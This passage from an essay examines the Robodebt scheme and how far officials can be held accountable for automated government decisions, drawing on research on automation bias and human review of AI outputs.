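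The economist John Quiggin argues in *The case for abolishing the NACC* (2026) that the National Anti-Corruption Commission has little or no capacity to act against politicians and senior officials. Robodebt gives his claim some support. The Commonwealth has now explained the debts, withdrawn them and paid compensation, as an institution should under the argument for derived authority. But it did most of this after the harm was done, and taxpayers have borne most of the cost.

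### Many hands, crumple zones and false reassurance

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. In Robodebt, one department knew the law, another ran the scheme, and ministers relied on both, so each could say that checking the use of averaging was partly someone else's job.

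This explains why it has been much easier to hold the Commonwealth liable than to hold anyone in it responsible. But individuals can still be to blame when many hands are involved, and Thompson didn't deny this. A large department depends on its staff to pass on what they know, and the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had intentionally misled the people who relied on them. They were responsible for that deception, even if better organisation might have made it harder.

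Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about people who get too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the reputation of the system and its makers. She applies this to the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to deal with a situation they didn't understand.

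Some professionals worry about this. Dr Sandra Johnson told an Australian Senate committee that doctors need legal protection from being held accountable for machines whose algorithms they didn't fully understand. Robodebt fits Elish's account less well, since the official findings have mostly been against senior people, not the staff who handled the files. While the scheme was running, though, the burden of its errors fell on the recipients, who had even less control over the system than the staff did and had to disprove its results or pay.

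In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can do harm, because a government can justify a dubious system by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. He would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using the system is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to accept that justification.

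Green writes about officials who check a system's outputs, but an outside investigation can also give false reassurance. The royal commission found that deception had helped shape Glenn's report, which the responsible minister then used to respond to criticism of the scheme.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes the related argument that by the time a person reviews an output, someone has already made the important choices about the system's objectives and data. The reviewer sees the effects of those choices but can't change them. The official who reviewed Ms H's file could have got her dates right, but could not have decided that the department should stop averaging.

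### Can people check a machine's work?

Green's argument depends heavily on how well people review a system's output, and experiments have produced mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments conducted in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of predictions about the teachers' performance, and also saw information that gave them reason to doubt the predictions. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human expert.

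In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither a preference for the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the experiment didn't test this.

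These results are less reassuring than they look, because an official who accepts all advice, whether it comes from an expert or an algorithm, would also show no preference for the algorithm.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a more direct test of whether people reject bad advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

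So training in the weaknesses of AI didn't fully protect the doctors from them. But the study was small, and because both groups had AI recommendations, it didn't measure how well the doctors would have done on their own.

How an institution sets up the checking also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to let wrong suggestions through, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was less work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

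A case from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. Call workers in Allegheny County use a computer-generated risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

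This conflicts with the study of doctors, and the difference between the tasks may not fully explain why. Both the call workers and the doctors had details about each case that could have made a wrong output look odd. But the workers were doing a familiar job with real children at stake, and the doctors' AI recommendations came with reasons, which may have made them more persuasive than a bare score.

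Even a careful reviewer may add little to a system that is usually right. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. An official reviews them all and catches half of the errors, but also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. She fixes 100 errors and introduces 98, leaving 198 decisions wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did slightly worse on average than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses tended to occur when the AI alone was more accurate than the people.

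The same official would be much more useful if she reviewed the decisions that claimants complained about. Suppose 400 people complain, and 150 of them have received wrong decisions. If she is as accurate as before, she corrects 75 of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes two or three of the right ones. This only works if people know enough to complain, and under Robodebt many didn't.

### Is this only bad administration?

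Someone who thinks that an accountable institution can lend its authority to AI outputs may reply that all these failures come from particular arrangements that a government can fix. Officials hid legal advice, letters were unclear, and nobody published the tribunal's decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important tribunal decisions, and letting independent experts inspect the rules that automated systems follow. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations because it thought that changes already made to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman should prevent similar corruption.

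The reply is valid but incomplete. Robodebt wasn't hard to understand, since anyone could check the averaging with a calculator. Human officials applying the same rule raised the same false debts in the first year, when staff manually followed the process that the department planned to automate. The case therefore doesn't show that people can't be accountable for automated decisions.

But the reply also makes the original view more demanding. Naming a responsible officer in a statute is no longer enough, because Robodebt had responsible people at every level. An institution that relies on its accountability has to show that the accountability works. Learned systems will usually make this harder than averaging did, because a tribunal member who could see what was wrong with dividing a salary by 26 may not be able to find the corresponding mistake in a model trained on a million past claims.

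### What a responsible person needs

An institution must explain its directives, correct them and bear the consequences, and each of these duties requires something of the people who carry it out.

To explain a demand, someone has to know how the system produced it and what legal basis it has, but they don't have to understand every line of code. For Robodebt, it would have been enough to know that the system averaged income, that most recipients' incomes varied, and that lawyers had warned against averaging. Morrison knew that the plan involved averaging and that officials had advised a change in the law, so he needed an explanation of why the advice had changed.

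Correcting a demand takes the power to change it and enough time to read the file. The Australian aged-care assessors had knowledge but no power to override a funding tool. Patricia Sparrow, who heads the advocacy group COTA Australia, told The Medical Republic that people need access to someone with the authority to review a decision and change it.

Staff time is expensive, but perhaps less so than governments assume. If a proper review of each of the 783,000 cases planned for 2016–17 had taken two hours, the department would have needed a little over 900 full-time staff, costing about A$110 million a year at A$120,000 each. The government expected its whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or A$340 million a year, so the reviews would have used up about a third of the savings. They would also have shown that many of the savings came from debts that nobody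 owed.

Bearing the consequences means that someone in the institution has something to lose if it ignores a mistake. The loss need not be a criminal penalty, and very heavy penalties could make things worse by giving officials more reason to hide problems. Prompt consequences may matter more than severe ones. If every tribunal case the department lost had automatically suspended similar debts until a court ruled on them, the department would have faced consequences in 2016 or 2017.

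One person doesn't have to meet all these conditions. In a large office, a lawyer may understand the rules, a manager may have the power to stop the system, and the minister may face the consequences. But they have to be able to rely on each other. In Robodebt, some lawyers knew about the problem, ministers had the power to end the scheme, and the recipients suffered most of the consequences. Either the knowledge didn't reach the people who could use it, or those people didn't act on it.

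### Does authority lapse all at once?

People may still have to obey an office that falls short of these conditions. All large offices make mistakes, and some of their staff are always too busy to check properly, so no tax office would have any authority if one wrong letter were enough to end it.

The Robodebt settlements suggest that one kind of demand from an institution can lose its authority while another keeps it. Some people answered the first letter with their payslips, and the department calculated a debt from what they had actually earned. Neither settlement gave these people any money, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail. A man whose payslips showed that he had received $600 too much probably did owe it, even though the department was demanding false debts from other people that same week.

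The loss of authority can be gradual within one kind of demand. Suppose two offices each send out 1,000 wrong demands a year. One corrects almost all of them within a month of a complaint, tells other people who may be affected, and changes its system. The other corrects a demand only when someone wins at a tribunal, and keeps sending the same demand to everyone else. A person who disagrees with the first office has a fairly good reason to treat its demand as binding while it looks into her complaint, because this lets the office work without settling every dispute in advance. She has much less reason to do so with the second office, and even less after it has lost 29 times.

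Raz and Darwall could both accept this. For Raz, the second office loses authority over people who would do better by trusting their own payslips, though it may keep authority over those whose records are worse than the office's. For Darwall, people must be able to reasonably accept the office's authority, and this becomes harder to expect of them as the office ignores more of its errors.

The law is less flexible, because a court has to rule on whether a particular debt is valid. Robodebts based only on averaging were invalid from the start, even in 2015, when someone could still have believed in good faith that the scheme would correct its mistakes. But a demand within the office's legal powers can remain legally valid long after the office has stopped answering for it. The recipient may then have to pay to avoid a penalty, even though the office has lost its moral claim to her obedience.

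Recipients also can't always tell which kind of demand they have received. In 2016 a letter based on averaging looked much like one that would lead to a real debt. It would have been reasonable to answer either letter with whatever payslips one had, since this was the best way to find out whether the debt was real. But someone who had reported her income correctly had good reason to refuse to pay until the department could tell her how it had arrived at $5,850.
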